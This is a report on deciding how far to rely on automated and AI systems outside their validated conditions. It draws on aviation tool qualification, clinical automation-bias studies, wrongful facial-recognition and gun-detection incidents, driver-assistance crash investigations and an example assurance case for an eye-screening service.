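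### Qualified tools in aviation and road vehicles

Two industries have long had formal rules for deciding when a tool's passing result can replace a person's work. One is aviation, where DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software and its companion, DO-330, covers tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts both as a way to show compliance but allows others, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

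A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Engineers can use an unqualified tool if they verify its output in full. How much evidence a tool needs depends on what its errors could do and how critical the software is. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D. Tool qualification has separate levels, of which level 1 is the most demanding.

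| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It checks work, and its pass also justifies skipping some other step | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It checks work and replaces only that check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same checker can need different evidence for different decisions. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) gives the example of a code analyser whose results engineers use to justify leaving out certain tests. For level A software, that use moves the analyser from qualification level 5 to level 4, and the engineers then need evidence of both how its developers built it and whether it works as specified.

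Pothon also argues that, in principle, two unqualified tools can't replace a qualified one, because unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used. This is stricter than the arithmetic for two checkers above, but it is reasonable because nobody has established either tool's error rate or shown that their errors are independent. Two qualified tools can sometimes each qualify at a lower level, but only if their developers have tried to prevent common errors, for example by using separate teams, different technical methods and no shared code libraries. Two language models trained on much the same text would be unlikely to meet that condition. These are one expert's views, and an industry forum failed to agree on the question. Pothon also acknowledges that projects have gained acceptance for pairs of unqualified tools in simple jobs such as comparing two files.

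ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar rule. Engineers ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to prevent or catch that error in some other way. The answers determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At the other two levels, engineers can qualify the tool by testing it against its requirements, assessing how its developers worked or, in some cases, relying on its record in earlier projects. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) points out that certification costs much more without a qualified compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), because engineers have to verify more themselves.

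It would be hard to qualify a language-model judge under rules like these. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software model checker, lists what DO-330 would require of that tool, starting with a document that specifies its intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage. A judge's developers can report that it caught 90% of the mistakes in a sample, but they can't specify which mistakes it will always catch. An aircraft maker could still use the judge to find extra faults, as long as engineers carried out every required check themselves.

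Qualification also lapses more easily than most software approvals. If a qualified checking tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA expects engineers to analyse the effects and verify the tool again. Each ESBMC release that changes what the tool can do may need a new qualification, which is a serious burden for software under active development. Most companies that use automated checkers have no such duty, but they can still ask which human check a passing result from each checker replaces, and whether anyone has tested the version in use for that purpose.

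## Whether human review makes the use safe

Many organisations that use AI in untested conditions have a trained reviewer check each output before anyone acts on it. This protects people only if the reviewer notices the bad outputs, and researchers have measured how often reviewers do.

### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

A reviewer may accept wrong advice because of automation bias, or ignore correct advice, which is called under-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation.

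In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The doctors first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing one from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64% of the time when CORA was right. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer 65% of the time.

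The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by copying all its answers. The doctors avoided only 31 of CORA's 92 errors and ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions it got right.

Those two rates give a rough idea of what review would achieve if CORA got worse. If a share $e$ of its answers is wrong, the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong is

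$$0.663\,e+0.104\,(1-e)$$

| CORA alone | Doctors alone | Doctors reviewing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% wrong, as in the study | 29% wrong | 17% wrong |
| 40% wrong | 29% wrong | 33% wrong |

If CORA were wrong more than about a third of the time, the doctors would do better without it, even though they reviewed every answer. This assumes that the questions are no harder for the doctors themselves and that they would still correct the same share of CORA's errors.

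### Why reviewers may catch fewer errors in new conditions

The second assumption may be too optimistic, because reviewers usually get to know a system while it is working well. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, imitated this. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

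People seem to check more carefully when they can see that a system is poor. Harvard's D3 Institute describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications using a better or a worse AI. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each application and verified its output, while those with the better one worked faster and delegated more. If a clinic moves a good system to an untested camera, staff could keep trusting it because of its past results even though it has become less reliable.

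The reviewer may also have no sign that anything has changed, since the photograph and the score can both look normal. Reviewers do not learn quickly from their mistakes either. *Validation is not enough* reports that confirming a diagnosis typically takes days to weeks and later outcomes can take months.

### Wrong advice in nursing and medicine

Morey, Rayo and Woods at Ohio State University tested how nurses respond to AI advice of varying quality (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Ohio State University, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care patients, rating their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the set-up, they also saw a predicted chance of an emergency, notes that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

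*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100% means the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger drop means participants worried more about the wrong patients. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got wrong.

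Most of the participants were students, but training and qualifications don't remove the problem. A trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given recommendations without the added errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

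The effect can be much smaller. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its error with harmful effect in only 12 of those. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, although students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points.

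Planted errors may be more misleading than the errors a real system makes, and they were far more common in the mammography and Pakistani experiments than in the pathology trial. An error rate of 30% or 50% would be unrealistic for a system in its validated conditions, but it is quite possible outside them. For example, the kidney model in the Toronto silent trial predicted a blockage in every kidney.

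### Whether displayed confidence helps

A confidence display is supposed to show reviewers where to look harder. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

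This is good evidence that a warning can help when it flags the right cases. But the ratings came from three other language models, not from ChatGPT's own confidence. Those models may have found the planted errors easy to spot. In unfamiliar conditions, they might make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and give its wrong answers a green light. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

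In the Ohio State experiment, participants saw the predicted chance of an emergency as a solid red bar. They followed the prediction even when it was wrong and the notes and the patient's data didn't support it. Rayo said that the bar overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

Citations can create false confidence too. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of its citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder.

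Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't protect clinicians from biased advice. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, described in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Reviewers may not be able to tell when wrong advice is misleading them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with wrong advice, but their confidence didn't track whether the advice was right.

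### When the AI does better alone

As in the skin-disease study, people with AI did worse than the AI alone in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study gave 50 doctors an hour for up to six written cases. Doctors with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* lists two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but the doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

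This is a serious objection to requiring a human decision everywhere. If a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error but overrules 3% of the right answers still makes the results worse. But these trials compared people and AI on written cases where the AI happened to be strong, so they don't support removing the reviewer where nobody knows the AI's error rate.

### How a face match sent Angela Lipps to jail

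In spring 2025, someone was using fake identity cards to steal money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures from the internet. The search returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential lead, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

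West Fargo police didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the lead with Fargo police. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. So the search had at best suggested whose face was on a card, but the detectives needed to know who had stood in the bank. Zibolski said they should have sent the surveillance pictures to the state's facial recognition centre.

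A detective then compared the pictures and wrote that Lipps matched the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. This was a weak check because the software had searched billions of photographs for a face like the one on the card, so anyone it found was likely to look similar. Lipps says in her lawsuit that she didn't even resemble the woman in the surveillance pictures.

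The case went to the state's attorney, and on 1 July a judge signed a warrant. Police arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, possibly partly because of unrelated probation violations, before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the detective, the state's attorney and the judge agreed on 23 December to drop the charges, and that she left custody the next day.

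At least three people reviewed the case before the arrest, but there is no sign that any of them looked for evidence other than her appearance. Her lawyers say the police knew she lived in Tennessee and never investigated whether she had travelled. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim in the lawsuit that West Fargo's and the state's policies already prohibited officers from relying only on a face match. No court has ruled on the lawsuit, filed in September 2026.

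### How a bag of crisps brought armed police to Taki Allen

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends. He had a bag of Doritos. Most of the timeline comes from the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the case.

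| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7.04pm | Omnilert's software | Flagged the bag as a possible gun, with 90% confidence |
| Within seconds | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Looked at the image, approved the alert and forwarded it |
| Within two minutes | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | Recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert, which sent a notice to everyone who had received it |
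| More than ten minutes later | The school's principal | Opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the police officer assigned to the school |
| 7.21pm | County police | Sent officers, after the school's officer had forwarded the screenshot |

Officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched the four teenagers. A state inspector general found that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives that needed no police response, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The 90% score was therefore probably badly calibrated for these schools, unless alerts with that score were far more accurate than the rest.

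Omnilert's staff looked at the same picture as the software and also mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that the company still maintained afterwards that the bag looked like a gun to most people. A second review, by officials, caught the mistake. They had a short video as well as the picture, which may have helped.

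The process for getting their decision to the police failed. The school system first said that the principal hadn't known about the cancellation, and a screenshot of the original alert wouldn't have shown it. The lawsuit also alleges that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

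### What makes review work

**Independent information.** Lipps' bank records could contradict the match because they did not depend on her face. In the screening example, a specialist's examination of the eye is much more independent than a second look at the same photograph. AI can also make two opinions look more independent than they are. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a doctor's own suggestion as if it were a separate conclusion. A second opinion from a chatbot is therefore more independent if the person asking leaves their own diagnosis out of the prompt.

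The reviewer has to use the independent information on the screen, preferably before seeing the AI's answer. The nurses' results show that displaying that information isn't enough.

Time seems necessary but not sufficient for good review. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review that attributes automation bias partly to attention. The more careful recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also spent longer on each application. But wrong advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had more than 12 minutes per case and could consult other sources.

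**Authority to overrule.** Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people be able to override the outputs of high-risk systems, but an override is of little use if it doesn't reach everyone who might act on the output, as the Allen case shows. One remedy would be to change the alert itself to "cancelled" and have the police confirm its status before sending anyone. Reviewers can also stop using their authority out of habit, as happened in the SCHUFA case, where banks refused nearly everyone with a low score. An organisation can check for this by counting how often its reviewers overrule the system and how often they are right to do so.

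If reviewers write down their own answer before they see the output, the organisation can tell whether the AI changed it for better or worse. The calculation for CORA was possible only because the doctors had done this. It is less clear whether this protects reviewers from wrong advice. Doctors in that study still abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong, and the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tried AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with the usual resources, so the order may matter less than expected. Recording an answer first also takes time, so a busy clinic might do it only for a random sample of patients.

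An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing in cases where it knows the output is wrong and counting how many they catch. The Ohio State researchers recommend a similar test before a system goes into use. They would test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between, and report the results for each group separately, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. They concede that such tests are slow and expensive.

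Planted cases during normal work would also give reviewers the quick feedback they otherwise lack, and might keep them alert. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers some indirect support for this, from an experiment in which 175 students classified made-up tissue samples. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. Whether planted cases keep professionals alert for months is still uncertain.

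A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing nearly 10% of such errors. The planted errors also have to resemble those that the new conditions would produce. A clinic that has just bought camera B could use that camera's photographs of patients whom specialists have already diagnosed with the disease, and attach a negative software result to each one. Staff would have to remove these cases before anyone acted on them and keep them out of real patients' records.

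## Setting limits on reliance and arguing that they are safe

A service has to decide before it starts which scores should lead to a referral, because testing the reviewers doesn't settle this. It has to write the decision down as a reliance limit, a rule for what an output may trigger, in which conditions, and what happens otherwise. The right limit depends on how likely the output is to be correct and how serious each kind of mistake is.

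### How likely disease must be before a referral

Suppose a person has the disease with probability $p$. Let $C_N$ be the cost of a needless referral and $C_M$ the cost of a missed case, each compared with making the right decision. If the service refers the person, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_N$. If it doesn't, the expected cost is $p\,C_M$. Referral is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_N < p\,C_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_N}{C_N+C_M}$$

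If a miss is nine times as harmful as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Among people exactly at the threshold, the service makes nine needless referrals for every case it finds, so the harm from those referrals equals the harm of the miss it avoids.

That 0.10 is a true probability in the community, but the software still reports scores on the referral clinic's scale. If only the prevalence changed, from 20% to 2%, the true odds of disease are 4/49 of the odds implied by the score. A true probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, therefore corresponds to score odds of 49 to 36, which is a score of about 0.58. A service that referred everyone with a score above 0.10 would include people with less than a 1% chance of disease. Among people scoring just above 0.10, it would make about 110 needless referrals for each case it found.

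People will disagree about the costs, so it helps to see how much the answer depends on them.

| Cost of a miss, in needless referrals | Refer above this probability | Score needed on the clinic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Prevalence matters about as much. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the score needed is 0.73 when 1% of people have the disease and 0.40 when 4% do.

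The consequences of errors also change with the workflow. A missed case that meant a few hours' wait in the referral clinic may mean a year without treatment in the community. The maker's preset threshold was for the clinic's decision, so even if it was sensible there, it may not suit community use.

This arithmetic doesn't account for the change of camera. It assumes that diseased and healthy eyes get the same scores as before, and camera B could change both. If its photographs are darker and the software gives diseased eyes lower scores, a person with a score of 0.40 might have a chance of disease well over 10%. Checking whether this happens requires local photographs of people whose diagnosis is known. The 0.58 setting is therefore reasonable to try in a silent trial, but not to use for referring patients.

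### When a human check is worth its cost

Many services add a middle band of confidence scores for which a person checks the output. The Alan Turing Institute suggests cutoffs of 98% and 85% for lane changes by automated cars, and 90% and 70% for fraud checks. It also cautions that fixed cutoffs can become unsuitable as conditions change.

The same costs can produce such a band. Suppose a specialist can review a photograph remotely for 0.3 times the cost of a needless referral, and is always right. If a miss still costs nine times as much as a needless referral, the remote check is worthwhile for anyone whose probability of disease is between 0.03 and 0.70. The service can clear people below that band and should refer people above it directly.

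If the specialist misses one in five diseased people when reading the photograph, the band shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the risk of wrongly clearing someone outweighs the saving, so the service should book the full examination straight away. A fallible check is therefore useful mainly when the alternative is to do nothing.

A company deciding whether to review work that an automated checker has passed can weigh the cost of a review against the cost of an undetected fault. Suppose that reviewing a piece of code costs $100 and an undetected fault costs $5,000. If reviewers catch every fault, review saves money when more than 2% of the work that passes is wrong. In the earlier example of a language-model judge, about 1% of passes were wrong on the original tasks and 19% on the harder ones, even though the judge's error rates were unchanged. The company could therefore skip review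 on the original tasks but not on the harder ones.

It is safer to state a limit as an outcome than as a score. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both. A factory might require that fewer than one in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect, with people inspecting whatever the software is unsure about. If 2% of products are defective, software and inspectors together can miss no more than one defect in 200, and the factory can check this by counting. The example of a score limit is a rule that medical software must not interpret a scan unless it is 99.5% certain. That rule depends on the score being well calibrated, so it could fail on a new scanner without any visible sign.

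### Four levels of reliance

There are at least four levels of reliance on a system, rather than just trusting or banning it. Each level needs its own evidence, its own fallback and a trigger for moving to a lower level.

| Level | Evidence needed | Fallback | Move down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act automatically.** The output triggers the action before anyone checks it | Error rates from these conditions, on enough cases to limit the worst error; a tested way to reject cases outside them | A person handles every rejected case | The version, equipment or population changes, or sampled errors exceed the limit |
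| **Advise only.** A person decides, using other information too | Signs that people decide better with the output than without it, including when it is wrong | The person decides without it | Reviewers miss planted errors, or stop overruling the system |
| **Record silently.** The system runs, but nobody acts on its output | A working connection, and a way to learn the right answers | Existing practice continues | The recordings are faulty, or the results are too poor to repair |
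| **Switch off** | None | Existing practice continues | – |

Each level of reliance applies to one output used for one decision, not to the whole product. The screening service could automatically book a specialist's appointment after a positive result, but use a negative result only to advise a nurse.

Lowering the level of reliance should be quick, and any member of staff should be able to start it. Raising the level should require new evidence and a named person's approval. After a switch-off, the next step is a silent trial, even if the supplier says it has fixed the fault.

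A more disruptive step down should require a stronger warning. In the earlier example of a detector for unfamiliar photographs, only 16% of alarms were correct. Suppose that acting on an invalid result is ten times as bad as having a person look at an ordinary photograph. By the threshold rule, an alarm then justifies sending that one photograph to a person if it has more than a 9% chance of being right, so 16% is enough. Suspending the whole service is far more disruptive, so it should require stronger evidence, such as a jump in the share of photographs that set off the alarm.

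The fallback needs its own test. Suppose the service screens 20 people a day and normally refers one or two of them. If it switches the software off and refers everyone, the specialists get about 15 times as many referrals. They might manage for a day but not for a month, so a longer suspension needs another plan, such as remote readers or postponed appointments.

Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, recommends that makers of automated systems widen the range of conditions the systems are used in deliberately and in stages, and define early-warning signs for each stage. The screening service could start with one site and one group of patients, which would also limit how many people a mistake could affect before anyone noticed it.

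### Whether to allow any use outside the validated conditions

Some people would forbid all of these levels except silent recording until a full local validation is complete, and the case for this is strong. A flat rule is easy to follow and audit, and exceptions tend to become routine. The benefit of an untested use is also a guess. The Toronto kidney model, for example, went from an AUROC of 0.90 to no better than chance. Under permissive rules, the people with the fewest alternatives would get the least tested tools, and makers would have less reason to test the tools for those people.

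Refusing to use a system also leads to errors. On an island with no eye specialist, refusing means that nobody finds the disease in the 20 people per 1,000 who have it. New patients never match the validated conditions exactly, so a rule that required an exact match would forbid almost all use. American law already reflects a version of this argument. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved use if its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks and there is no adequate approved alternative.

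The threshold rule helps to show when the second position is right. Compared with no screening at all, the software does more good than harm if the cases it finds outweigh its needless referrals:

$$C_M\times\text{cases found} > C_N\times\text{needless referrals}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this holds whenever more than one flagged person in ten has the disease, which means a positive predictive value above the same 0.10 as before. With the old sensitivity and specificity, that value would be 0.27, so the software could perform a good deal worse with camera B and still be better than nothing.

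The service can also check this, because specialists examine everyone it flags. If 27 of the first 100 people examined had disease, the true share would be roughly 19% to 37%. The service would have to screen about 1,500 people to reach 100 examinations.

The calculation fails if a negative result changes what people do. Someone who would have travelled to the mainland for an examination but stays at home because the software cleared them may be worse off than with no screening. The island could avoid much of this harm by acting only on positive results and telling everyone else that they haven't had an eye examination. Needless referrals could also take appointments from people who need them more.

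Graded use seems justified when the law allows it, the available alternative is worse, a mistaken action is easy to reverse, and the service records outcomes and sets an end date for the use. A city clinic with specialists on site meets few of these conditions, so it can wait for the trial.

### Limits in the manual and limits in the product

Developers can state a limit in the instructions or build the product to enforce it. American investigations of driver assistance systems show how much this choice matters. These systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road all the time.

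In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

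A very similar crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Tesla's manual said Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the software would work on any road with adequate lane markings. About ten seconds after the driver switched on automatic steering, the car hit a truck at 69 mph and the driver was killed.

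Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it and can use it safely by staying attentive. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told the NTSB that it had no plans for a way to verify that carmakers enforced their limits.

Tesla's argument depends on drivers staying attentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had still met Tesla's criteria for engagement. NHTSA didn't rely on a simple comparison of crash rates, because Tesla's crash data had gaps and other makers had even less data.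 It found that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operation.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars. The remedy, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, was a software update that added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, about 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

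It is less clear whether the update was enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, which made that limit closer to advice than to enforcement.

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways that Ford has approved, which is the kind of safeguard the NTSB had asked for. Yet two fatal crashes happened on such highways, eight days apart in early 2024, killing three people in total. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how a Ford in San Antonio and another in Philadelphia, each travelling at more than 70 mph at night, hit stationary cars without braking.

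The map limited which roads drivers could use hands-free, but it didn't ensure that the car could handle what was on them. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Emergency braking needed high confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to reach that confidence in conditions like these. Hands-free driving was still available at up to 80 mph, and in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

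A high confidence threshold for braking makes sense if needless braking is dangerous and an attentive driver will deal with what the system misses. Without an attentive driver, a miss is far more dangerous and the threshold is too high. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances that each reset the timer for the inattention warning. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. When investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the monitoring camera recorded the test driver as looking at the road.

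The NTSB approved of the restriction of BlueCruise to mapped roads but recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on and allow less speeding. Ford responded, according to Collision Repair Mag, that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in the system. That may be true, but it's a weak defence, because the system could have worked as designed and still had its limits in the wrong place.

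A product can also be designed to detect when it is reaching its limits. Tesla's more advanced assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later version of the detector might have affected three of the nine.

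NHTSA upgraded that investigation in March 2026, and drivers' inattention also remains a problem. In a September letter, a congressman cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas (CNA, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). In October, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was on (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

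These investigations show that a warning in a manual is weak protection, and that an enforced limit covers only what its designers chose to enforce. They can't show how many crashes enforced limits prevent, because nobody has compared similar drivers with and without them. For the screening service, software that reads the camera's name and rejects unapproved models is much better than a line in the instructions. If an island clinic has good reason to use another camera, the software could allow an override that records the reason, labels the result as unvalidated and expires after a set time.

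NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, is a useful model for writing step-down triggers. The agency asks which poor conditions the system detects and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it can't detect. It also asks how long each step takes, from when the problem comes into view to the warning and the handover.

Suppose a clinic tests 20 people a day, and a scratched lens takes a working week to show up in its statistics. By then, 100 people have had an unreliable result, and about two of them have the disease. The trigger should therefore require the clinic to call those 100 people back as well as stop further tests.

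### An assurance case for the screening service

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits a top claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The most useful part is often the list of what engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would defeat a claim if they were true.

Suppose the screening service has now completed its local trial. It tested 5,000 people with usable photographs from camera B, and specialists examined all of them. At a threshold the service had fixed beforehand, the software flagged 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 245 of the 4,900 without it.

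The top claim might then be: "Until the end of 2027, it is acceptably safe to refer the people this software flags and invite everyone else back in a year." The service also has to define "acceptably safe", which here means that a specialist examines at least 80% of people with the disease and finds it in at least one in ten of the people referred.

The claim holds only under the validated conditions. The patients are adults who come for a routine check in this region, and about 2% of them have the disease. Community staff with the same training as in the trial take the images with camera B. The software is version 1.0 with the local threshold, and its output is used to decide on referral, not treatment.

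| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score.** The software flags at least 80% of diseased people with usable photographs, and at least 10% of those it flags have the disease | The trial: 90 of 100 flagged, so the true rate is probably 82% to 95%; 27% of flagged people had the disease | The supplier has changed the model; new staff take worse photographs; one site did much worse than the rest |
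| **Detector.** Photographs from other cameras, or of poor quality, get no result | A rule that reads the camera's name; a test with files from other cameras and deliberately poor images | Some files lack the camera's name; a scratched lens still produces sharp-looking images |
| **Reviewer.** Specialists correct the software's false alarms and don't dismiss real disease | Direct examination of the eye; a second specialist's findings on a sample of patients | Specialists see the score first and defer to it; a backlog leads to hurried examinations |
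| **Fallback.** Anyone without a result gets an examination within a month | Attendance records; a practice day with the software switched off | People don't come; specialists can't cope with a long suspension |

All four sub-claims can look sound while the top claim is false. Suppose that 10% of people with the disease have eyes too cloudy for a usable photograph, and half of them never come to the follow-up appointment. If the software flags 90% of the others, and everyone flagged attends, 86% of people with the disease get an examination. But if the software's true sensitivity is 82%, which the trial can't rule out, only 79% get one, which is below the service's standard. The fallback claim should therefore include an attendance target as well as an offer of appointments.

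The layers can also fail together. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Burton describes failures at several levels, including software that didn't correctly detect the pedestrian, a safety driver who didn't notice the problem, and a company that didn't supervise its drivers properly. Similarly, a human reader in the screening service adds little protection if the reader and the detector make mistakes on the same photographs.

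The service can deal with a doubt in three ways. It can find evidence that removes the doubt, for example by asking the supplier to confirm the model version every month. It can accept the doubt and say why, as it might with the ten people the software missed, who will be invited again in a year. Or it can rely on the software less. If nobody knows how well the software works on photographs taken by new staff, a nurse should treat the results from those photographs only as advice until a sample has shown that they are good enough.

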